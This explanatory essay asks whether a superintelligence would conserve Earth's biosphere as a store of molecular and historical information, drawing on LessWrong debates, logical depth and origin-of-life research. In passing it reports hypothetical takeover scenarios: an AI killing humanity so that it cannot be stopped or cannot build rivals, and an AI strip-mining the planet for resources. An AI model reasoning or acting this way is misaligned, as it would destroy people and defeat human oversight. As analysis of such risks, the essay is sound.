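# Would a superintelligence preserve the biosphere for the information it holds?

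## The question and where it came from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, including science and engineering. Most people who write about such a system ask what it would do to humanity. Some have also asked what it would do to the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the ecosystems they form. It might preserve them because it could learn from them, or it might use the same matter and sunlight for something else, perhaps after taking a copy.

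A compact version of this dispute appeared in October 2008, in the comments under *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), a post about persevering with hard research problems by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. A commenter called Nominull3 remarked that if history remembered Yudkowsky at all, it would be because the first superhuman intelligence had not destroyed the world, and history with it. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought a superintelligence was more likely to take an interest in conservation than to destroy the world, because nature contains "a synopsis of the results of quadrillions of successful experiments in molecular nanotechnology" and quite a bit of information about the history of the world. Tyler considered this valuable whatever one's goals. Readers of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post, voted Tyler's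 comment down to −23.

A third commenter, Tiiba2, guessed that an AI could redo all of those experiments from scratch within three days if it started as soon as it left the laboratory, or maybe within nanoseconds if it waited until it was a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer with the mass of a giant planet.

Tyler replied that real experiments take time, especially when each one has to wait for the result of the last, and that not all of nature's experiments were small. A superintelligence would run its own experiments but would also, like human scientists, harvest existing results, which looked like vastly less work. Tyler conceded that the AI might eventually replace DNA and protein with something better and lose interest in much of the old biosphere. But that would take time, and even then the AI would probably want to keep some of the biosphere to help it understand its own origins.

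So neither of them disputed that nature holds useful results. They disagreed about how cheaply an AI could get the same results elsewhere.

### Two kinds of information, two kinds of value

"Experiment" is a metaphor, since nobody designed the trials. A mutation alters a molecule, the organism carrying it leaves more or fewer descendants, and over many generations the versions that work accumulate. People who otherwise disagree share this metaphor. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also describes organisms as marvels of nanometre-scale engineering. But Yudkowsky and Soares take them as a hint of what a smarter engineer could build, and don't expect the need for physical tests to slow a superintelligence down much.

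Tyler's first comment treated two distinct kinds of information as one. Molecular information is what one can learn from organisms about working molecules: genes, proteins, metabolic pathways and how they interact. An enzyme that digests wood, for instance, shows one way to arrange atoms so that they digest wood. Historical information is what organisms and ecosystems reveal about how life, and eventually the AI itself, came about. Comparing the gene for that enzyme across a hundred species shows which lineages are close relatives and roughly when they split.

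Even if Tiiba2's guess were right, it would only cover molecular information. A fast enough laboratory might produce enzymes as good as any in nature, but the same methods could not reveal what happened on this planet, because rerunning evolution produces a different history.

A second distinction is between final and instrumental value. An agent places final value on something it wants for its own sake, and instrumental value on something it wants as a means to another goal. A hiker who loves a forest places final value on it. A drug company screening the forest's fungi for antibiotics may place only instrumental value on it, and may lose interest once the screening is done. Tyler's argument deliberately relies only on instrumental value, because it is meant to work on an AI that does not care about nature at all.

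### Why intelligence alone does not decide it

We can't assume that a superintelligence would value living things or even be curious about them. The standard argument for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. He allows some exceptions (a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long), and the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Still, scientific curiosity comes first in Bostrom's list of traits that nobody should simply assume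 a superintelligence will have. An AI that wanted only to count sand would preserve beetles only if they helped it count.

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics and evolution, rejects this picture for current AI systems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that language models absorb both human knowledge and human values from human writing, so they do not acquire intelligence separately from values. He adds that an intelligence without such values would run into the frame problem because, with no sense of what is relevant, it would face more possible consequences than any computer could work through.

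Bostrom and Heylighen disagree less than it seems, at least on the first point. Bostrom describes systems that could exist, while Heylighen describes one existing family of systems, which he says has no drives of its own. A superintelligence that develops from language models and keeps what they took from human writing may well inherit some human affection for nature, which would give it a reason to spare a forest regardless of the information it holds. If it ends up with some other goal, the only question left is whether the biosphere has instrumental value.

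*The Basic AI Drives*, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro posted in 2007, argued that AI systems with harmless-looking goals would still tend to behave in harmful ways unless their designers took care to prevent it, because certain drives appear in any sufficiently advanced system. Bostrom's version of the idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things have instrumental value for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Examples include better technology and continued existence, since an agent can rarely advance its goal after it is gone.

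The list also includes resources. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and this includes the carbon and water in a forest and the sunlight that falls on it. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may not limit how much of these resources an AI would use. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using materials to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for the materials.

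But Bostrom also puts many kinds of information on the list. In the usual formal model, the value of a piece of information is a difference:

value of information = expected result of the best decisions made with it − expected result of the best decisions made without it

In this model the value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. It is zero for a fact that will never affect a decision. This is a problem for the "whatever your goals are" part of Tyler's claim. Beetle genomes are useful to an agent that still has molecular engineering to learn, but they may be worth nothing to a sand-counter whose technology is complete.

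Instrumental convergence therefore gives both sides some support. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists both resources and information as ways for an agent to gain power over outcomes. He finds some truth in the convergence thesis, but he proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options an agent might face. Sometimes the ranking depends on the agent's final goals. The fate of a rainforest looks like such a case, because keeping it leaves the agent with more to study but less to build with.

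Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that something would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to catastrophic lengths. The third is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. His target is the argument that AI will seize power over humanity, but the point applies to both parties in the 2008 exchange and its successors. Showing that atoms or genomes would be useful to a superintelligence does not show that it would strip the planet for the atoms or guard it to keep the genomes. Each side still has to say how large the benefit is and what else the agent cares about.

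### What could happen to nature

There are three broad outcomes in dispute.

The superintelligence might leave nature alive, which could mean anything from an untouched planet to a few reserves. Tyler's long-run forecast was closer to a few reserves.

A superintelligence might instead record nature and then dismantle it. Only a digital record would survive, meaning a stored description of organisms and ecosystems, such as genome sequences or scans. How much information this preserved would depend on how good the record was. A catalogue of every genome in a wood, for example, would leave out which fungus was growing on which root. In a LessWrong discussion about the value of preserving reality, one commenter distinguished two kinds of scanning. The commenter described scanning something and keeping the data as a form of freezing it, though perhaps a very weak one, and scanning it, computing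 some statistics and throwing the data away as killing it.

A superintelligence might instead use up nature without keeping any meaningful record of it. In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, plex (2024) argues that planets are an inefficient use of atoms for most purposes, since millions of tons of rock lie under each square metre of usable surface. Self-replicating factories could strip-mine the Earth, launch the material into space and build structures there to capture much of the Sun's output. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that harvesting the Sun's greater resources would not stop the AI from harvesting the biosphere too.

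Tyler's 2008 argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If nature is valuable for the information in it, a superintelligence has a reason not to use nature up before recording that information. It could still record nature thoroughly and then demolish it, because an agent that wants only the information has no use for the original once it has a perfect copy. The argument supports conserving nature, rather than just harvesting its information, only if the copy would be imperfect in some way that matters, the living original would go on producing things worth knowing, or leaving it in place would take almost no resources.

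### Saving nature and saving people

The survival of the biosphere and the survival of humanity are separate questions, and an answer to one can mislead about the other.

A superintelligence could keep the forests and remove the people. It might even have a motive to do so, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, possibly a rival to the first. It could also keep people alive without forests, if it were capable enough to supply air, food, water and warmth in closed habitats while it used the land outside for other purposes.

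plex wrote the 2024 essay because many people find comfort in a picture borrowed from other disasters: after a nuclear war, plants and animals reclaim the cities. The comparison fails, in plex's view, because an AI that had killed everyone would still be there afterwards, competing with plants and animals for the same sunlight and atoms. In the discussion that followed, plex put the chance of nature surviving an AI that had wiped out humanity at under 0.1%. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt said around 1%, and admitted to no real confidence that plex's number was too low. If the AI killed most people but not all, however, Cotton-Barratt's estimate for nature rose to tens of percentage points. These are personal guesses with no model behind them. What is informative is the size of the jump, which suggests that in Cotton-Barratt's mind an AI that spares some people is far more likely to be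 one that spares other living things.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected to the starting point. He thinks total human extinction is unlikely even if an AI with unintended goals takes over, partly because such an AI might be very slightly kind and partly because it might have reasons to make deals. If people survive with even a tiny share of the resources, they could protect some wildlife and probably would. The survival of wildlife, however, would do little to help people survive.

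Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page on their book's website. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. Given the technology, many people would also alter the screwworm fly so that its larvae no longer ate living flesh. If an AI somehow acquired a similar urge to conserve, it might keep human beings but remove their capacity for music or loneliness.

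Edits of this kind would also make nature less useful as historical evidence. A screwworm fly redesigned to cause no pain is a poorer record of how screwworm flies evolved. An AI that kept nature for its historical information would therefore have a reason to leave it unchanged, while one that kept nature because it liked it might try to improve it.

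## The argument that reading nature is cheaper than repeating its experiments

The case for conserving nature as a store of molecular information is an argument about costs. Tim Tyler's comments in the 2008 exchange only sketched it. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Molecules that do a useful job are rare among possible molecules, so finding one takes a great many trials.
2. Evolution has already run the trials, and living organisms carry the molecules that worked.
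3. Reading a result from an organism costs less than finding it again.
4. Nobody knows in advance which results will matter.

If all four hold, an AI that still has molecular engineering to do loses something when it destroys an organism it has not studied. It also can't tell which organisms it could do without.

The argument depends mostly on the difference between the work needed to read nature's results and the work needed to find them again by search. Elapsed time is a poor measure of work, since a boulder can sit in a field for a million years with little happening to it. Evolution's four billion years alone therefore don't show that the search took a lot of work.

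### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, found a way to distinguish an object's age from the work it took to produce it. In the abstract of his *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), reprinted in the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he writes that a random sequence, a row of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas seem trivial, but the human body and the digits of π do not, because they contain evidence of a long and eventful origin.

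In the same paper Bennett argued that the value of a message is the work it saves its receiver. Surprise alone doesn't make a message valuable, because a list of coin tosses is as surprising as a message can be, and nobody would pay for one. An almanac of the positions of the Moon and planets contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from doing the calculation. If a genome is like an almanac, destroying it may mean that someone has to repeat the calculation.

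To measure the work, Bennett imagines a universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program, and looks for the shortest program that outputs a given object in digital form. He treats this program as the most plausible explanation of the object, much as scientists prefer the hypothesis with the fewest arbitrary assumptions. In *Organized Complexity*, Delahaye and Vidal (2016) define an object's logical depth, to a first approximation, as the time its shortest program takes to run.

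That version is fragile because a program one bit longer might finish in a billionth of the steps. Bennett's full definition, restated in his essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), therefore uses two numbers. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be.

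The surplus bits measure how much luck a quick origin would require, with each one standing for a coin toss that happened to come out right. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, states the idea in terms of probability. Feed random bits to the computer as a program. Let P(x) be the chance that it outputs x and stops, and P<sub>t</sub>(x) the chance that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

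P<sub>t</sub>(x) / P(x) < 2<sup>−b</sup>

With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps account for less than a millionth of the total chance of getting x, so it would take a one-in-a-million coincidence for x to have arisen that quickly.

A perfect crystal is shallow because a short program can specify the arrangement of a few atoms and repeat it, finishing almost at once. A random string is also shallow. No program much shorter than the string can produce it, so the best one just contains the string and prints it, which is quick. A genome seems to be deep, because the most economical explanation anyone has for it is a long history of mutation and selection, and a program that replayed this history would run for a very long time. It isn't a repeated pattern, and random sequences of the same length would almost never build an organism. In *Measuring Complexity*, the computer scientist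 Nick Szabo (1994) makes the same contrast between a hot gas and the DNA of a California condor. Both take a huge number of bits to describe, but Szabo thinks depth comes closer than a count of bits to measuring what is valuable.

An object is not deep just because it is old. Bennett notes that an old rock may contain isotopes that reveal when it solidified, but the rock is not deep if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. The definition also covers every possible program, including ones that look nothing like the natural process. If a program could produce a genome quickly through a shortcut that no organism ever took, the genome would be shallow despite its four billion years of evolution.

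Bennett proved a slow growth law for depth. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do it only with low probability. In his example, a flask of sterile broth soon fills with bacteria if a single bacterium is added, but otherwise stays sterile, even though the second law of thermodynamics would allow the broth to turn into bacteria by itself. The seeded flask is consistent with the slow growth law because the first bacterium already had nearly all the depth of its descendants.

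This is very close to the claim Tyler's argument depends on. Someone with a specimen can multiply it in a day, while someone without one has to repeat the long process that produced it. Delahaye and Vidal explain why that process is long. They describe evolution as computation with a memory, in which DNA stores earlier results so that later ones can build on them. An AI that threw away the stored results would have to rebuild the early ones before it could get to the later ones.

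But nobody has shown that genomes are deep. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) calls life "presumably" the prime example, and nobody can settle the matter by calculation, since no general procedure computes an object's depth. Bennett says one can prove that an object is deep with exponential effort, but can never prove that one is shallow. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) raises the further problem that some highly organized objects may have little depth, because what matters about them is information rather than calculation. A town's telephone directory is probably one of these, since it is useful and hard to compress but quick to print. Some of what organisms contain may be more like a directory than an almanac, and depth would undervalue it.

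### Two tools from bacteria

In 1966 the microbiologist Tom Brock and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, were studying life in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. According to *Decades on, bacterium's discovery feted as paragon of basic science* (Devitt, 2013), scientists then believed that life, or at least photosynthetic life, could not exist above 160°F (71°C). Brock and Freeze found a bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, living in the scalding water of Mushroom Spring. *The Thermococcales as a model system*, a review of heat-loving microbes, dates their isolation of it to 1969.

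Its use came from the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique for multiplying tiny amounts of DNA that Kary Mullis did not invent until 1983. Each cycle heats the sample to about 95°C to separate the two strands of DNA, then an enzyme called a DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each strand. Mullis and his collaborators began with a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The heat destroyed this enzyme, so they had to add more in every cycle.

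They tested several heat-loving species and settled on *Thermus aquaticus*. Its polymerase, now known as Taq, survives the heating, so a machine could run the whole process unattended. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*, a case study of how PCR reached the market, reports that David Gelfand and Susanna Stoffel led the purification and that it took three weeks of overtime. *Preparation and application of Taq DNA polymerase monoclonal antibody* dates the enzyme's introduction into PCR to 1988. People had known the bacterium for about two decades before they used it this way, counting 22 years from the first fieldwork or 19 from its isolation.

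Three weeks is a good estimate of the time it takes to read a result from nature. Searching for the result instead would have taken the people involved a practically unlimited time, because nobody in the 1980s could have designed a heat-proof polymerase from scratch.

The case also supports the premise that nobody knows in advance what will matter. A student first described the enzyme in her master's research, and Ishino and Ishino (2014) write in *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* that nobody then foresaw how famous it would become. Brock likewise told Devitt, "I wouldn't have predicted it," about the bacterium.

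CRISPR took longer. In 1987 a Japanese group that included Yoshizumi Ishino found an odd repeating stretch of DNA in *E. coli*, which microbiologists had been growing since the 1880s. *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018) calls this the first hint of what is now the leading tool for editing genomes. According to *On the Origin of CRISPR Cas* (2019), only specialists were interested in the system for more than 20 years.

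*CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* describes the steps in between. In 2005 researchers noticed that the stretches between the repeats closely matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. In 2007 Barrangou and colleagues altered the CRISPR region in *Streptococcus thermophilus* and changed which viruses the bacterium could resist. In 2012 Jinek and colleagues showed that a single piece of guide RNA could direct the system to a chosen stretch of DNA, and by early 2013 researchers were using it to edit the genomes of mammalian cells.

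This history gives less support to the idea that reading nature takes little work. The sequence was available in 1987, and it took 25 years, with experiments on living bacteria and viruses, to find out what it was good for. Reading a genome usefully means finding out what its parts do, which is a research programme of its own. A superintelligence would surely do this faster than people did, but it would also search for new molecules faster. The argument therefore depends on the ratio between the two speeds, and we can learn little from human history about what that ratio would be for a much better engineer.

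Both cases were also picked in hindsight because they succeeded. A fair estimate of what nature's information is worth has to include the organisms that turned out not to help. Ishino and Ishino describe a less successful search in *Pyrodictium occultum*, a microbe that grows at 105°C. They hoped its polymerase would be even tougher than the ones already in use. Neither of the two polymerases they found did better in PCR than one they already had, and they stopped working on them for that purpose.

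### Keeping everything because nobody knows what matters

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, extends the premise about unknown uses to all information. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses future AI systems and tries to persuade them, whatever their goals, to spare humanity. One passage argues that Earth may have value as information because it may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe. Turchin reasons that the more an AI knows, the better its chances of surviving in the long term. Since it does not know which information is critical, he concludes, it should keep all of it, including Earth.

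In the same section, Turchin acknowledges that keeping the whole planet would take the most resources of any option for an AI in its early stages. He also says Earth is doomed if the AI is in a rush to build a large Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that captures its energy. He estimates the chance that a message like his would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%.

Not knowing which information is critical is not enough reason to try to keep all of it, partly because that is impossible. In *Computation and Civilization*, a talk about computing and what civilization ought to preserve, Bennett (2013) estimates that each square metre of Earth sends about 10<sup>30</sup> bits a year into space as heat. Newly formed rock captures about 10<sup>22</sup> bits in a lasting form, or one bit in a hundred million. Most of what happens on Earth, such as where each raindrop fell, leaves no trace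 here that anyone could recover, so much of the information was lost before any AI could try to preserve it.

So an AI needs a rule for choosing what to keep. In his talk, Bennett suggests valuing complex things because they are hard to replace. This rule favours a living planet over an asteroid of the same age, since nearly everything on the asteroid may be like the old rock, whose history a computer could replay quickly. It gives Turchin a better reason to single out Earth than rarity does, because many rare things are worthless.

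Bennett was proposing a standard for ethics, but he saw that a nuclear weapon is complex without being good. He suggested counting the consequences too, since a bomb that destroys a city destroys far more complexity than it contains. He still doubted that many people would adopt a mathematical ethics. An AI could use the rule just to avoid repeating work, without adopting the ethics.

But the rule protects much less than Turchin wants. Copying an object hardly changes its depth, and Bennett says that even one DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history behind it. He thinks it especially bad to destroy the last copy of a good book or the last individual of a species. By this standard the second beech wood is worth very little if the first contains the same species, and frozen samples might do as well as either wood. Mullis and his collaborators didn't need the hot spring to get *Thermus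 aquaticus*, because Brock and Freeze had left samples in a culture collection.

### Something that works as well

A more basic objection is that logical depth is the cost of producing one exact object, and engineers seldom need an exact object. They need something that does the job. What an organism saves them is therefore

saving = cost of finding anything that works as well − cost of reading the organism

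If many different molecules would do the same job, a searcher only has to find one of them, which may take far less work than recreating the organism's own molecule letter by letter.

Bennett's own remarks about genomes lend this some support. Proteins that seem to do the same job in different species can differ by several per cent. He calls these differences frozen accidents, choices that could just as well have gone another way. A program that outputs one particular genome has to get every accident right. An engineer doesn't care about them, though a historian of life would care a great deal. Delahaye and Vidal dismiss the information in a series of coin tosses as useless, because any other random series would serve the same purpose. By the same test, if another polymerase would serve, the particular sequence of an existing one is worth much less than its depth suggests.

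Other polymerases did work, and Ishino and Ishino list several. One from *Pyrococcus furiosus*, called Pfu, withstands more heat than Taq and makes fewer mistakes, but it works slowly. Another, from *Thermococcus kodakarensis*, is both fast and accurate. Ishino and Ishino say that scientists choosing an enzyme for this work generally ignore the biology of the organism it came from. If *Thermus aquaticus* had died out in 1960, PCR would probably have arrived a little later with a different enzyme.

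But all of those substitutes came from organisms too. So although no single species was essential to PCR, we can infer very little from its history about how the inventors would have managed without any heat-loving microbes. Engineers have since made better enzymes, but they started from the natural ones. Changing one amino acid in Taq made it much better suited to sequencing DNA. *Extreme thermal environments* describes Neq2X7, a fusion enzyme that joins a polymerase from one heat-loving microbe to a DNA-binding piece from another. It copes well with long stretches of DNA and with contaminants.

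Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and having it makes a large family of other deep objects quick to produce. His examples are mathematical, but a natural enzyme that serves as the starting point for dozens of better ones plays a similar role. This is probably the best reply to the objection about substitutes, because even if an AI never uses Taq itself, having Taq may shorten its search for whatever it uses instead.

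How much reading nature shortens the search depends on what the AI already has. Bennett also defines depth relative to another object: y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x runs slowly. For a superintelligence, x would include everything people have published about biology. A genome could be extremely deep on its own but have very little depth relative to x, especially if the AI had already studied a closely related organism.

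The slow growth law counts steps of computation, not the time or money they take. One of Bennett's slides shows a page from an early twentieth-century table of logarithms, which took a lot of tedious work to compute and saved engineers from repeating it. The number of steps behind the table hasn't changed, but the table has lost most of its value because a pocket calculator does those steps in an instant. Nature's results could lose value in the same way if computing became fast and cheap enough and if simulation could replace physical trials. The guess in the 2008 thread that an AI might redo evolution's experiments in three days was, in effect, a guess about how little time each step would take.

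### When DNA and protein are out of date

Tyler concedes that a superintelligence might eventually replace DNA and protein, which weakens the argument considerably. The results stored in organisms are solutions to particular problems, such as how to copy DNA, digest wood or keep a membrane sealed, always in water and with parts that a cell can make. A superintelligence that no longer used DNA would have no use for a better way to copy it.

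The chance of a replacement depends partly on how good life's machinery already is. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, it is close to a physical limit. DNA stores a bit in fewer than 50 atoms, and in the essay's account every part of life's machinery is as small as it could be in principle. If that were right, a replacement could gain little by being smaller, and living things might stay instructive for a long time.

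The figure for DNA is impressive, but the broader claim goes too far. The first 292 of Taq's 832 amino acids form a separate section with a different job from copying DNA. Ishino and Ishino mention a version with the front end cut off that still worked, and in 1994 researchers combined it with a second polymerase to copy a stretch of DNA about 35,000 letters long. So a good part of the natural enzyme is unnecessary for someone who only wants to copy DNA. An engineer might also want speed as well as small size, and according to the same essay, a computer chip processes information much faster than a living cell does.

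Some lessons from organisms would probably still apply after the switch to other materials. A catalyst built from those materials has to hold the reacting molecules in the right positions, and an enzyme shows one arrangement that works. But an AI could learn such general lessons from a limited number of well-chosen enzymes, without needing every species.

Tyler was probably right that the switch would take time, at least while new materials have to be physically built and tested. During that time, the AI might still find a faster way to build something it was working on by examining a previously unstudied microbe. Once the new technology worked, the AI would have little engineering reason to keep the microbe or the hot spring it lived in.

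## The argument that life on Earth is historical evidence

An AI that had moved beyond DNA and protein might still want to know where it came from. Tim Tyler mentioned this in 2008 as a reason to keep some of the biosphere. Other comments on LessWrong, apparently also Tyler's, argue that the knowledge would be useful because a superintelligence that spreads through space may eventually meet aliens, or machines built by them, and these could be the biggest threat it faces. Earth is the only known place where life has produced technology, so its history is the best available evidence of what such aliens might be like.

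The commenter applies this argument even to an AI that has no human values and whose only goal is to make gold atoms. Such an AI would have no interest in history for its own sake. But a hostile neighbour could reduce the amount of gold it makes by destroying it or by seizing the stars it planned to convert. Long before any meeting, the AI has to decide how many resources to put into defence and how quickly to claim distant stars. Better forecasts would improve those decisions, so evidence about aliens has instrumental value for almost any large, long-term goal. It would be useless to an AI with one small job to finish this week, or to one that was certain it was alone. The commenter doesn't claim that every superintelligence, or even 99% of those people are likely to build, would study its origins for this reason.

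Even if the aliens are probably machines, studying biology could help an AI predict what they are like, according to *Our Reality*, an online essay speculating that our world is a simulation run by an AI with an arbitrary goal. Evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than engineers can, so an AI could first work out which creatures tend to evolve and then which machines they tend to build.

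The LessWrong comments are mostly about preserving people, whom the commenter expects to remain informative for billions of years. But the commenter also thinks AIs would probably keep a large part of the ecosystem, because people appeared only late in the history that led to AI.

### What genomes add to fossils

Written records cover only the last few thousand years of life's history. Fossils go back billions of years, but they mostly preserve shapes, and we can learn little from a microbe's shape about how it lived.

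Living genomes fill some of the gap. Every known organism descends from the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, a microbe that nobody has found as a fossil. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, reconstructed it from the genes of its descendants. To date it, they used genes that had already duplicated before LUCA lived. LUCA passed on both copies, so each copy has its own family tree, and the same later splits between lineages appear in both. Each split must have the same date in both trees, which helps narrow down the dates. They used microbial fossils and chemical traces in old rocks to tie the trees to actual years, and estimated that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, give or take 0.1 billion.

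The team also compared the histories of individual genes with the history of the organisms carrying them to infer which genes LUCA had. They estimate that it had around 2,600 proteins, about as many as a modern bacterium. It lived without oxygen, had an early immune system and belonged to an established community of microbes. A fossil of a single cell probably couldn't show that the cell had an immune system.

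Reconstructing the past relies on small differences between species that an engineer looking for a good enzyme can ignore. Historical information therefore gives an AI a reason to care about many more species than molecular information does.

Reconstructions of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) are still uncertain. Crapitto, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor*, compared eight earlier reconstructions and found that no two were even moderately similar, although some agreed well with the consensus of the rest. Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, describe LUCA as one of the earliest stages that standard methods of comparing genomes can reach. The origin of life, which matters most for guessing how common aliens are, came before that.

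### What one planet can show

The date for LUCA has already changed one estimate about life elsewhere. Life appeared early in Earth's history, but a selection effect weakens this as evidence that life starts easily. Suppose intelligence always takes about 3.7 billion years to evolve, and the brightening Sun will end the biosphere about 0.9 billion years from now. Then life had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for intelligence to evolve on Earth at all. Intelligent observers would therefore tend to find that life began early on their own planet, even if it usually started late or never.

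Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this effect and works out the least that the timing can favour a fast origin of life over a slow one. With Earth's figures, the formula is

minimum odds = lifespan of the biosphere ÷ (2 × time before the first sign of life)

Kipping puts the lifespan at 5.3 billion years, counting from the first oceans. The oldest fossils date from 0.7 billion years after the oceans formed, which gives odds of 3.8 to 1. The genome-based date for LUCA shortens the delay to about 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1. Genes from living organisms therefore substantially changed a forecast about other planets, and a gold-making AI would find that kind of information useful.

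But these odds measure how far the evidence should shift an opinion, so the conclusion also depends on the starting opinion. An AI that began by thinking a slow origin a thousand times more likely might still think it 77 times more likely afterwards. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) had already found that the starting assumptions dominate the answer, and that life's early start is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also concluded that the early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities. Kipping adds that the LUCA date may prove wrong and that planets like Earth may be rare.

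Spiegel and Turner point out that a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence. If an AI wanted to know how common life is, it would probably learn more from one unrelated microbe on Mars than from another million species on Earth.

Brewer and colleagues give a good example of what can and can't be learned from a sample of one. Alice has spent her whole life in a cell. She knows she was born in Wales but has never learned the population of any country. If she starts out treating every possible split of people between Wales and the United States as equally likely, she gives Wales a 50% chance of having more people. Taking her own birth into account raises this to 75%. That one observation changes her estimate a lot, though in the wrong direction, since Wales has fewer people. She learns nothing from it about how many people there are in total, unless she already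 believed that the total was connected to the split.

An AI from Earth would be in a similar position. Its origin on a rocky planet with oceans would be some evidence that a good share of technological life begins on such planets, but not evidence about how many civilizations there are.

Alice's case assumes that she is as likely to be any one person as any other, and the same assumption implies that Earth is an unrepresentative planet. *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (2015) compares this to nationality: a random person is more likely to live in China than in the Cayman Islands. If some kinds of planet support larger populations, most observers will live on them, even if most inhabited planets are of another kind. An AI could correct for a bias like this if it knew the direction, but some biases remove the evidence entirely. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) notes that observers can only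 find themselves on planets that nobody else has invaded. An AI therefore can't use the fact that aliens have left Earth alone to estimate how often they invade, which may be what it most wants to know.

The biosphere is more useful for questions about what evolution tends to produce, because one planet contains many partly separate trials. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, which suggests that such eyes might also evolve elsewhere. But there has been only one technological species to study, and all the trials began from the same ancestor.

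### Whether the originals have to survive

The usual reply on LessWrong was that even if Earth's history is valuable evidence, a superintelligence may not need anything alive to use it. It could build good models of aliens without keeping people alive, and one commenter thought that a single human generation would supply more than enough data. It might learn more by studying AIs, which would exist anyway and could be more varied than people. Or it could breed new life forms to test particular hypotheses, instead of relying only on what happened to occur in history.

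Someone in the same discussions answered that people use only a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, and that a model might always fall slightly short of the original. The next reply was that killing humanity early on might benefit the AI slightly more, by improving its chance of not being stopped. This objection is much weaker when applied to the biosphere as a whole, because ecosystems such as rainforests can't shut down an AI.

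A simulated history contains only what its builder knew or guessed, so it can't reveal a mistake in those guesses without independent evidence from the real past. *Our Reality* describes an AI running a huge number of simulations that each take little compute, and in which most of human history is probably fake. These might be good enough for estimating which kinds of mind evolve, but the AI would still need real evidence to calibrate them against. A good archive might be enough for that, since the reconstruction of LUCA used gene sequences, which a computer can store. What such an archive would miss depends on how thorough it was.

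In another objection from LessWrong, a commenter accepted that the AI would want to study its origins but questioned what this would protect. They argued that the more effort an AI puts into modelling aliens, the fewer insights each further effort yields, so it would devote only a tiny share of its resources to the subject. They also pointed out that the motive protects neither quality of life nor lifespan. An accurate re-creation of the past would include much misery and early death, and its subjects might be brains in vats. A faithful exhibit of wildlife would likewise include parasites and their victims, and it might need only a few of each.

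In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very unlikely that an AI would care specifically about preserving its history, and specifically about keeping humans alive for that purpose. Even if it did care about preserving its history, they write, it might preserve people's brains in amber or keep a digital file describing how their atoms used to be arranged. They mostly expect a superintelligence to just kill everyone, though they don't rule out that it would keep records, or emulated humans that it runs now and then in a controlled setting.

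The first part of this answer doesn't rebut the argument about aliens, because the gold-making AI needs a forecast whether or not it cares about history. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect a superintelligence to learn useful things about the world without anything like human curiosity. The point about the file is much harder to rebut, since a file may be enough to make the forecast.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible way they know of for humanity to go on living after such an AI. The AI's probes meet distant aliens who have their own superintelligence, and the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and use it to run digital humans in a kind of zoo. They do not consider this a happy ending. The scenario implies that Earth's history could be worth something in trade as well as in forecasting, but the aliens are again buying a copy.

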